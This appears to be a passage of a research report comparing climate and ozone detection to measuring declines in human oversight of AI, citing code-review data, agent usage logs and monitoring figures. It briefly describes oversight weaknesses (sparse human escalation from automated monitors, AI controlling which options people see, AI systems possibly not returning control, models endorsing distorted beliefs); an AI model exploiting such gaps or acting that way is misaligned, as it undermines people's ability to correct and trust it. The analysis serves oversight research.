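The evidence is only suggestive, because temperature records since about 1850 contain just a handful of swings this long, and scientists have debated for years how much of the Atlantic's slow variation comes from aerosols. But it supports Cohn and Lins's worry about slow natural swings, at least for particular regions. If the true uncertainty of a trend were 50% larger than a model implied, the formulas from the previous section would make the wait about 31% longer.

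### What has emerged in the records

In their 2020 paper, Hawkins and colleagues took both signal and noise from observations and used simulations only to test the method. They compared local records with the smoothed global temperature, as Hawkins and Sutton had done, but measured change relative to 1850–1900.

Oxford has annual temperature records going back to 1814. For each degree of global warming, Oxford warmed by about 1.45°C, which gives a signal of 1.72°C by 2018. The noise was 0.54°C, so the signal-to-noise ratio was 3.2. The city's growth probably contributed 0.1 to 0.2°C of the warming.

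This result differs from the earlier projection that many places outside the tropics would not pass 2 until after 2060, mainly because that projection used a later starting point. Hawkins and Sutton measured change from 1986–2005 because they thought the recent past mattered most for adaptation, so they left out the warming that had already happened. A date of emergence therefore means little unless the baseline is given with it. Hawkins and Sutton also mapped half-years, which are noisier than full years.

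Hawkins and colleagues call a climate "unusual" by late 19th-century standards when the signal-to-noise ratio is above 2, "unknown" above 3 and "inconceivable" above 5. More than half of the world's land had passed 3, and large parts of the tropics had passed 5. Single months are noisier, and about 40% of land had become unusual in its warmest month and 20% in its coldest.

The IPCC's 2021 assessment reached a similar conclusion. Its *Figure TS.3* shows that the pattern of emergence in observations agrees with the pattern in simulations. *Figure TS.23* shows when warming passed a ratio of 2 in each region, with one map for each of two temperature datasets so that readers can see how much the dates depend on the data. On one of the maps, regions where measurements cover less than half the area are grey.

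A study reported by the German science news service idw found that human-caused warming had not clearly emerged in parts of the subpolar North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. Parts of the North Atlantic have warmed little, probably because changes in ocean circulation have cooled them. Models and observations disagree in these regions, so simulations are unreliable for predicting when the warming will emerge there.

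Changes in rainfall are harder still to detect, because rainfall varies so much and because climate change makes some regions wetter and others drier. Hawkins and colleagues found ratios above 1 in only some regions, including west Africa, Chile and south-west Australia, which have become drier, and Argentina and the far north, which have become wetter. Averaged across Britain, rain on the wettest day of the year has increased by about 11% for each degree of global warming, but the increase has clearly emerged at only a few individual locations.

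### If the instruments had existed in 1860

All these dates depend on when and where people took measurements. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) asked when scientists could first have detected human influence if modern instruments had been available from 1860. Their answer is a detectable date, the earliest that adequate measurements could have revealed the change, rather than a detection date, when somebody actually found it.

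They used simulations from nine climate models and looked for a fingerprint, the pattern of change that a particular cause should produce. Carbon dioxide warms the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, by trapping heat, and cools the stratosphere above it by helping the air there lose heat to space. The sun, volcanoes and internal variability produce different patterns.

In *On human fingerprints of climate change*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) test for the signal by measuring how closely each year's map of simulated temperatures resembles the fingerprint, which gives one number per year. They then calculate the trend in that number from 1860 onwards and compare it with trends of the same length in the noise. As the record lengthens, the signal's trend becomes easier to distinguish from the noise.

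The cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere would have been detectable by about 1885 with global measurements, and by 1894 with measurements from northern mid-latitudes alone. Carbon dioxide had risen little by then. Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, written by the researchers, puts the rise from 1860 to 1899 at 10 parts per million, compared with about 54 from 2000 to 2024.

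Warming in the troposphere emerged only in the second half of the 20th century, although the imaginary instruments had been measuring it since 1860. One reason is that natural variability there looks more like the human fingerprint. The choice of where to measure changed the date of emergence by at least 65 years.

The emergence dates depend on how accurately the models simulate natural variability. The researchers compared simulated and observed variability and found no errors large enough to overturn the result, but no satellite recorded the stratosphere in the 1880s. The signal is better supported. *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* reports that satellites have since measured strong cooling in the middle and upper stratosphere, in line with the simulations. It also rejects a contrary claim in the US Department of Energy report that Dessler had criticised.

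### Ozone loss from 1950

In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment for ozone, the stratospheric gas that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. They imagined that satellites as good as today's had measured ozone from 1950.

To estimate when ozone loss emerged, researchers ran one model 16 times from slightly different starting conditions, with the same history of industrial chemicals, greenhouse gases, volcanoes and sunlight. The average of the runs gave the signal, and the differences between them gave the noise. At each height and latitude, the researchers fitted a trend from 1950 to 1951, then from 1950 to 1952, and so on up to 2000. They counted ozone loss as having emerged once the trend exceeded 1.96 times the noise and stayed above that level for the rest of the period.

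Ozone loss emerged first in the tropical upper stratosphere, in 1957. The losses there were smaller than at high latitudes, but they emerged earlier because ozone varied very little.

| Where ozone was measured | Detectable date |
|---|---|
| Tropical upper stratosphere | 1957 |
| Whole upper stratosphere | 1959 |
| Northern mid-latitudes, all heights measured separately | about 1963 |
| Whole middle stratosphere | 1968 |
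| Antarctic lower stratosphere | 1976 |

The total amount of ozone overhead would have been a poor early warning of ozone loss. From 1950 to 1960, its natural variability at every latitude was at least twice the loss. Changes at different heights can also cancel out in the total, which can hide the layer where the loss is clearest.

Someone monitoring ozone at the time would probably have needed longer to detect a trend than these dates suggest. As with Li's formula, a single observed record would have had only about an even chance of showing a significant trend by 1957. Guan and colleagues also removed the effect of the sun's 11-year cycle, which nobody could have done in 1957 because they estimated that effect over 1950 to 1990. Without this correction, the earliest date is 1963.

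The earliest dates also depend on one model. A second set of simulations, from nine models, showed similar patterns for 1965–1979, but it began in 1960 and so could not test the result for the 1950s. Satellite measurements agree well with the model's year-to-year noise in the upper stratosphere, but they cover too few years to check the noise in 15-year trends.

Low noise also makes it easier to see when a remedy is working. In observations from 2005 to 2019, the recovery of ozone in the upper stratosphere was ten times the noise. In the lower stratosphere, neither the satellites nor the model showed a significant global recovery. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* suggests that the first signs of success in cutting greenhouse gas emissions may appear in the stratosphere, because large natural swings obscure them at the surface.

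### What simulations can show that one record cannot

With many simulations of the same history, researchers can average away the internal variability and see how much the emergence date depends on luck.

Simulations also let researchers remove one cause at a time, whereas a satellite measures only the net change. Guan and colleagues ran four more simulations in which ozone-destroying chemicals stayed at their 1950 levels while greenhouse gases rose as they did in reality. Ozone in the middle and upper stratosphere increased. In the real world, greenhouse gases had therefore been offsetting some of the ozone loss and delaying its detection.

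In these runs, ozone in the lower stratosphere fell after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo if levels of ozone-destroying chemicals were high, and rose if they were low. An analyst who estimated the effect of eruptions from recent decades and used it to correct records from the 1960s could therefore adjust them in the wrong direction.

The timing of an eruption can also affect when changes emerge. In a simulation described in *Timing of the Departure of Ocean Biogeochemical Cycles from the Preindustrial State*, Pinatubo erupted just as changes in some measures of ocean life were about to emerge, and delayed their emergence by 5 to 10 years.

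All of this requires a model that can simulate the system without the change, and nobody has such a model for a profession or a government.

### Why the real discoveries came later

The gaps between detectable and detection dates range from about a decade to more than a century.

| Change | Detectable date | Detection date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human influence on climate | about 1885, in the stratosphere | 1995, in an IPCC assessment | about 110 years |
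| Ozone loss in the upper stratosphere | 1957 in the tropics | late 1980s | about 30 years |
| Ozone loss over Antarctica | 1976, in the lower stratosphere | 1985 | about 9 years |

The first gap depends partly on what counts as detection. In 1990 the IPCC expected "unequivocal detection" of the stronger greenhouse effect to take at least another decade. In 1995 it said that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Santer and colleagues list these statements alongside later ones, which became steadily firmer. The IPCC did not call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021, so requiring that word for detection would put the date 26 years after the 1995 statement.

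A lack of instruments explains much of the delay. Global monitoring of the atmosphere began with weather balloons in the 1940s, and satellites followed in the late 1970s. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a simple model to predict that carbon dioxide would warm the troposphere and cool the stratosphere. According to Scientific American, scientists could not test the prediction then because they had no long records from the middle and upper stratosphere.

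But perfect measurements would have helped much less in the troposphere, where scientists with records going back to 1860 would still not have found a human signal until after 1950. Ozone researchers had a similar problem. They had been measuring ozone from the ground since the 1920s, but the early losses did not show up in the total amount overhead, which was the measure policymakers came to rely on.

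The way analysts handle data can delay detection by several more years. Leaving the solar cycle in the ozone data would have delayed the earliest detection by six years, and combining all heights into one total would have delayed it further. An analyst could have had good reason to make either choice, because the data available in the early 1960s were too limited to estimate the solar effect well, and total ozone determines how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground.

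Scientists also had no reason to look for ozone damage. Industry was already using carbon tetrachloride widely as a solvent in the 1930s, about two decades before the chemicals called CFCs became common in refrigerators and spray cans. Guan and colleagues estimate that carbon tetrachloride accounted for about 69% of the human contribution to ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the upper stratosphere in 1950. Nobody had yet proposed that such chemicals could damage the ozone layer. In 1973, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, James Lovelock and colleagues wrote that CFCs in the atmosphere posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone the following year.

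Even then, the theory led scientists to focus on the upper stratosphere. The severe losses over Antarctica depend on chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles, and scientists worked out those reactions only after they discovered the ozone hole. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued CFC production to eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7%, and public interest faded. When Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported large losses over Antarctica in 1985, other scientists were shocked.

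Guan and colleagues say we cannot know whether earlier detection would have changed what people did. Santer and colleagues think earlier knowledge of climate change could conceivably have led to earlier cuts in emissions. The history of ozone suggests that a convincing theory can be enough to start action. The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole and about a decade before observations confirmed ozone loss in the upper stratosphere.

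## What would count as a decline in human oversight

Anyone monitoring human oversight could choose a poor indicator, as ozone researchers did when they relied on the total amount of ozone overhead. The amount people use AI is the easiest thing to count, but it is weak evidence of how well they can check AI.

### Three quantities in one code review

Before a change to a program goes live, a second programmer usually reads it and can approve it, ask for corrections or reject it. If AI writes many of a team's changes and also helps review them, any one of three things can change while the other two stay the same: AI adoption (the share of reviews that involve AI), AI dependence and human oversight.

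AI adoption can rise without a decline in human oversight. For example, the team might add an AI reviewer whose comments appear only after the human reviewer has finished and rarely add anything. AI then takes part in every review, but the human reviewer catches the same faults as before and would do so without the AI.

A review team becomes more dependent on AI if its experienced reviewers retire and their replacements learned the job with AI. The team still uses AI as often as before and catches as many faults, but the newcomers couldn't do the work without it. Regular practice without AI would reduce this dependence, even if the team kept using AI for all its real work.

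Oversight can decline even if people keep their skills and don't use AI more. For example, if a manager triples the number of changes that each reviewer has to approve in a day, reviewers won't have time to read the code.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, gives a reason to doubt that AI adoption and human oversight are independent. General-purpose AI saves labour by doing a person's analysis for them. To find an error in that analysis, a reviewer has to know the right answer already or work it out separately, which cancels the saving. If so, organisations get the promised automation only to the extent that they relax oversight. The argument is convincing for work that takes as long to check as to do, but weaker for code, because a reviewer can test a change without rewriting it. To show that adoption has eroded oversight, researchers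 have to measure the two separately.

### Telling good use from bad

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish between empowering and disempowering uses of AI. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost anything important, and many people would welcome the change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to distinguish helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence. It suggests that time-series methods might detect disempowerment early, once the concept of disempowerment is clearer.

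In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if the skill was integral to one of these. Their example of a harmless loss is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. By the same reasoning, forgetting the syntax of an old language would not disempower a code reviewer, but forgetting how to recognise a security flaw would, because she would then approve changes that she would reject if she understood them.

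The forum post suggests several remedies, including interviewing users. The one that comes closest to measuring oversight itself is to test the overseers by sending them examples they ought to flag. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also calls for explicit tests of reviewing power to replace claims that a human is "in the loop", since a recorded review may come from someone who lacked the time, expertise, evidence or authority to object.

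Such tests need to include sound work too, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes the risks introduced by human intervention among those that effective oversight should reduce, so false rejections also matter.

The planted flaws also have to resemble the ones the AI makes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, defines a coincident-failure ratio, which is the checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. Suppose the AI puts a flaw in 10% of changes and reviewers miss 20% of planted flaws. If they miss the AI's flaws equally often, the ratio is 1 and 2% of changes go live with a flaw. If the ratio is 2, they miss 40% of the AI's flaws and 4% of changes go live with one. The ratio could rise from 1 to 2 over several years while the miss rate on planted flaws stayed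 the same. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which is a reason to expect their errors to be somewhat correlated.

A comment on the forum post adds that these tests concentrate on expected kinds of failure and ignore institutions. Staff may notice a fault but keep quiet because they fear liability, or report it to someone who responds slowly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a check for part of this problem, and the author's own approval queue failed it. The check follows a proposed action through the system to see whether a rejection blocks every way of carrying it out.

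Another remedy is to ask people to predict what the system will do, because reviewers who can't predict how an AI will handle a new request will struggle to prepare for its mistakes. But people can predict a system perfectly and still have no power to stop it.

Self-reports are easy to collect, but they could improve while oversight gets worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

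Formal measures of power don't rely on people's impressions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses "empowerment", which measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If an assistant starts opening a door that you used to open yourself, you may still get through it, so a measure of which places you can reach would show no change. Your empowerment would fall, because your actions no longer affect whether the door opens. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) instead subtracts what a person can expect to achieve while interacting with the AI from what they could originally have achieved alone, judged by their original goals.

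Researchers can calculate such quantities only in a model small enough to list the possible outcomes. A further objection, from the forum post, is that a remote control for the universe would give you enormous formal power, but you wouldn't be particularly empowered if nobody told you what the buttons did.

### RAND's model of who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, approaches the problem using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. As *Aggregation* explains, a social choice rule takes each member's ranking of the options and produces a group ranking or a winner.

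In this theory, a coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

Suppose a committee of five approves software releases by majority vote. Any three members can decide, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, all of them human. If an AI system takes one seat, only four of the 10 are still entirely human. If AI systems hold two seats, only one coalition is entirely human. If they hold three, none is, and the AI members can approve a release without any human support. The human share of seats falls steadily from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40%, much more slowly at first than the share of coalitions that are entirely human.

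The approach requires identifying the members, the options and the rule for choosing between them. This is feasible for a committee or a software project with written permissions, but much harder for a market or a culture, where nobody formally decides.

Membership in a minimal coalition also reflects authority, which a person can have without using. If every change needs one human and one AI approval, every minimal coalition includes a human, even if the humans approve everything within two seconds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as expecting overseers to watch for anomalies, avoid relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs and override them. A list of permissions can show only whether overseers are allowed to override the outputs.

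Moon and Boudreaux recognise that humans can lose influence while still taking part in decisions. They describe three ways humans can lose influence: people drop out of the deciding group, AI systems join it, or AI controls the agenda by choosing which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. If an AI discarded most designs before a meeting, the human committee would still have the same votes. To measure the AI's influence, somebody would have to sample the discarded designs and ask the committee whether it would have preferred any of them.

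In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator, or a board of five people who must agree unanimously on every choice. An analyst would therefore have to check who is in the coalition before concluding that humans had lost control to AI.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend monitoring the composition of coalitions over time. One way to turn this into a yearly number, invented for this report, is to fix a list of decision types, sample 500 decisions each year with the same proportion of each type, and record the share that could not have gone ahead without a human. If the true share is about 90%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. A fall to 85% in the next sample would be 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is statistically significant.

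But formal authority usually changes in steps. The share might stay at 90% for three years, then drop to 60% on the day a manager lets the AI approve small changes alone. Formulas for steady trends don't fit such a series well, unless it averages many organisations that make the change at different times. Anyone with access to the permissions could also date the drop exactly. A slower loss, in which people keep their place in the coalition but catch fewer faults, is the most likely to stay hidden.

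### Power between groups of people

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose tracking the power that academia, civil society, the technology sector and government have over one another. For each pair, they would record the resources one group has, how it can use them, which behaviour of the other group it can affect, how much it can affect that behaviour, and the burden the influence places on each side. The four groups have 12 such relationships, counting each direction separately, so these six dimensions would give 72 entries.

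The index has no data yet. Kim and colleagues propose choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. They don't treat equality as the target, because governments, for example, should have more power than companies to make regulations.

The index is better suited to measuring whether AI helps some people gain power over others. It was not designed to measure human oversight and would do so poorly. If a technology company gained influence over a ministry, the index would change even if the company's staff had full control of their AI. And if all four groups lost control of their AI systems at the same rate, the disparities between them might not change at all.

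### Signal, noise and baselines

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Many systems could log override rates automatically, but these rates depend on both how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors. Suppose reviewers override the AI only when it is wrong. If it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch 80% of its errors, the override rate is 8%. That rate would fall to 4% if either the reviewers' catch rate or the AI's error rate halved. Telling these cases apart requires a separate estimate of the AI's error rate.

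The amount of human review is just as ambiguous. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm switching from the first system to the second could cut its human review by about a quarter and still meet the same reliability target.

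| Indicator | Signal | Main noise | Baseline from before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work using AI | A rise, which shows adoption only | Changing definitions of AI use | Near zero, but says nothing about oversight |
| Override rate | A fall that better AI doesn't explain | AI error rate, mix of tasks | None, except for older automation |
| Review time | A fall for work of equal difficulty | Size of changes, better tools | Often, in old logs |
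| Planted faults caught | A fall, with false rejections steady | Difficulty of faults, small samples | Only where someone ran such tests |
| Work done without AI | A fall in quality or speed | Staff turnover, difficulty of tasks | Sometimes, in old work records |
| Predicting the AI | A fall in accuracy | New versions of the AI | None |
| Self-reported control | A fall | Mood, question wording | Partial, in older surveys of control at work |
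| Decisions that need a human | A fall | Reorganisations, mix of decisions | Yes, from old rules and permissions |
| AI Power Disparity Index | A widening gap between groups | Changes of experts or indicators | Partial, for resources such as funding |

Where no baseline exists, staff who still work without AI could provide a comparison, though they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. A new version of the AI can also cause a level shift in most of these series. As a precaution, evaluators can keep some planted faults the same from year to year and add new ones that match the current AI's mistakes. The fixed faults show whether reviewers have changed, provided nobody learns to recognise them.

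### If people can take the work back, have they lost anything?

Employers delegate to staff without losing control of the firm, and it is reasonable to think people can delegate to AI in the same way. A team that lets AI approve 80% of its changes but can end the arrangement tomorrow may simply have found a better use for its time. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations.

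*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. It reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and cannot realistically restore it. But it warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, so a right to revoke is not enough. RAND gives three reasons people might be unable to take control back: the AI systems in charge might not return it, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many connected decisions could be very costly.

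A withdrawal drill would test the last two. Two teams that both let AI approve 80% of changes might switch it off for a month. One would return to its old speed and catch rate within a week, while the other would need six months because its senior reviewers have left. Both had the same adoption rate and the same right to revoke, but the second team could not have used that right without halting its work. Dependence therefore eventually affects oversight. Reviewers who learned their job with AI can still reject a single bad change, but their employer will find it much harder to stop using the tool.

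The first team has not shown that it would know when to take the work back. One test would be to plant faults among the changes that the AI approves alone and record how long people take to notice them. If nobody notices, the team has lost part of its oversight, however quickly it could resume the work. If people notice promptly, can stop the AI and can take over at an acceptable cost, then the defenders of revocable delegation are right that a fall in the share of changes that humans review is not a decline in oversight.

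The drills would have to be repeated, since a team that can recover this year may not be able to in five years. They should also be unannounced, because a manager with a month's notice could bring back a retired reviewer for the drill.

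## Usage logs from deployed AI systems

AI products and code archives record what people do whether or not anyone plans to study it, whereas someone has to organise a withdrawal drill. An AI product's logs begin when the product launches, so they contain no baseline from before AI. Records of the work itself, such as a company's archive of code reviews, can go back years further.

### How long people leave an agent alone

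Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model. Most of the findings come from Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. The researchers divided its work into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

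The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the tool or given it harder work, and the product was also improving.

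After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. New users alone can change a percentile substantially. If they doubled the number of turns and all their turns were short, the new 99.9th percentile would equal the old 99.8th, and the longest turns would seem to shrink even though existing users had not changed their behavior.

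### Experience is not calendar time

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

This is a difference between people with less and more practice, not a trend over time. Suppose the share of sessions in which people approve everything stays at 20% for newcomers and 40% for veterans, and each group accounts for half of all sessions. The overall rate is 30%. If a wave of newcomers then doubles the number of sessions, the rate falls to 25%, and if growth later stops and everyone becomes a veteran, it rises to 40%. The overall rate can therefore fall or rise without any change in the habits of newcomers or veterans.

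The comparison may not show how individual users change. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Their later sessions also often used newer models. To separate the effect of practice from the effects of newer models and other changes over the period, researchers would have to follow the same users and compare people who started in different months.

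Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every command has little reason to interrupt and may be clicking without reading.

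A count of interruptions doesn't show whether users stopped the right actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Researchers would need a controlled test to find out whether experienced users catch more errors or fewer.

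One of Anthropic's series does run over calendar time. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Like a falling override rate, this decline could mean that Claude needed less correction or that staff corrected a smaller share of its mistakes. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

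Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved. If agents take on more complex work, the overall share of actions involving a person will probably fall, even if people supervise each kind of task as often as they do now.

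Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise, so heavy delegation is not in itself a sign that people have lost the ability to do the work.

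The mix of tasks people used the tool for also changed during those seven months. According to *Seven Months In* (2026), a commentary on the study, debugging fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operations work rose from 14% to 21%. Such a change can alter any average. For example, if users interrupted 10% of debugging turns and 5% of all others, the fall in debugging alone would lower the overall interruption rate by about a tenth.

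### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied their definition of disempowerment to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A transcript rarely shows a user's real values or later actions, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for harm to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It also rated conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including "reliance and dependency". For reliance and dependency, "moderate" means that a user has difficulty functioning without AI, and "severe" means that the user cannot function without it. This rating is the closest any of these logs come to measuring AI dependence, but it is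 based on what people disclose, and someone who could no longer do her job without AI might never mention it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. The low figure for software is weak evidence about oversight of coding agents, because the ratings cover users' beliefs and values, not whether users notice faults in code.

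The researchers checked the classifier against human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human one. This test is lenient, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. Even a low error rate can also distort the measured rate of rare cases. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would add 0.05 percentage points to a rate of less than 0.08%.

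Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to see whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The researchers say they cannot attribute the rise to any single cause. Risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics cannot explain the whole rise. The sharp increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to disclose personal troubles.

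Another possibility is that the people giving feedback, or their reasons for giving it, had changed. Suppose five of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and another 50 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 75 and the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though the number of disempowering conversations hasn't changed.

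### Research led by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting share as 1% in March. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

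The rise is large enough to be clear without a trend test, but how much working practice changed is less certain. The headline figure includes only work above a threshold, so if much of the work was just below it in February, a small improvement in Claude could have pushed a large share over it.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, based on internal records such as Slack messages. A newer model might rate the same work more generously, or staff might have started describing their work differently. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. People could rate a random sample from both months, without knowing which month each item came from, to test how much the AI rater had affected the result.

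The index measures delegation, so it largely misses human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that under the definition of "leads", a person supervises, corrects and approves the work but does not have to understand it.

Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that human reviewers see little of the agents' activity. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, and an automated monitor screened every action before it happened. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to people. The number escalated doesn't show whether these were the transcripts people most needed to see. To find out, somebody would have to search a sample of the other transcripts for problems that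 the system had missed.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output with AI within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes.

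| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share accepted into the product | 91% | 85% |

The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues also describe the acceptance rate as essentially flat, but the share of changes not accepted rose from 9% to 15%. The increase could mean that reviewers rejected more changes or that developers abandoned more AI-written experiments. After accounting for author, month and size, AI-written changes were as likely as others to be accepted.

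The total number of code changes had tripled since early 2025, but based on the shares in the table, people were commenting on only about 1.7 times as many changes as before. The number that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold.

Whether this counts as a decline in human oversight depends on which row of the table we use. A manager watching only reverts would have seen no sign of trouble. But the revert rate depends on how many faults the AI introduces, how many the automated and human reviewers catch, and how many of the rest somebody later notices. Better AI could hide weaker human review, much as changes at different heights cancelled out in total ozone. People who look at less code may also notice fewer faults, which would keep reverts low. He and colleagues treat the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it does not measure defects, incidents or maintenance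 problems.

The study separates experience from calendar time better than the Claude Code logs do. Developers began using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after starting with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. The main estimate of the total effect is a factor of 1.46, less than the overall doubling, which also includes company-wide changes. The researchers could not make the same comparison for human review, because its decline is a single trend for one company. Near the end of the study period, the company also began routing some changes through automated approval, which may have suddenly lowered the human share.

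### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar decline in public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Their data cover between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter from 224 organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, in which they detected no AI-written changes, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

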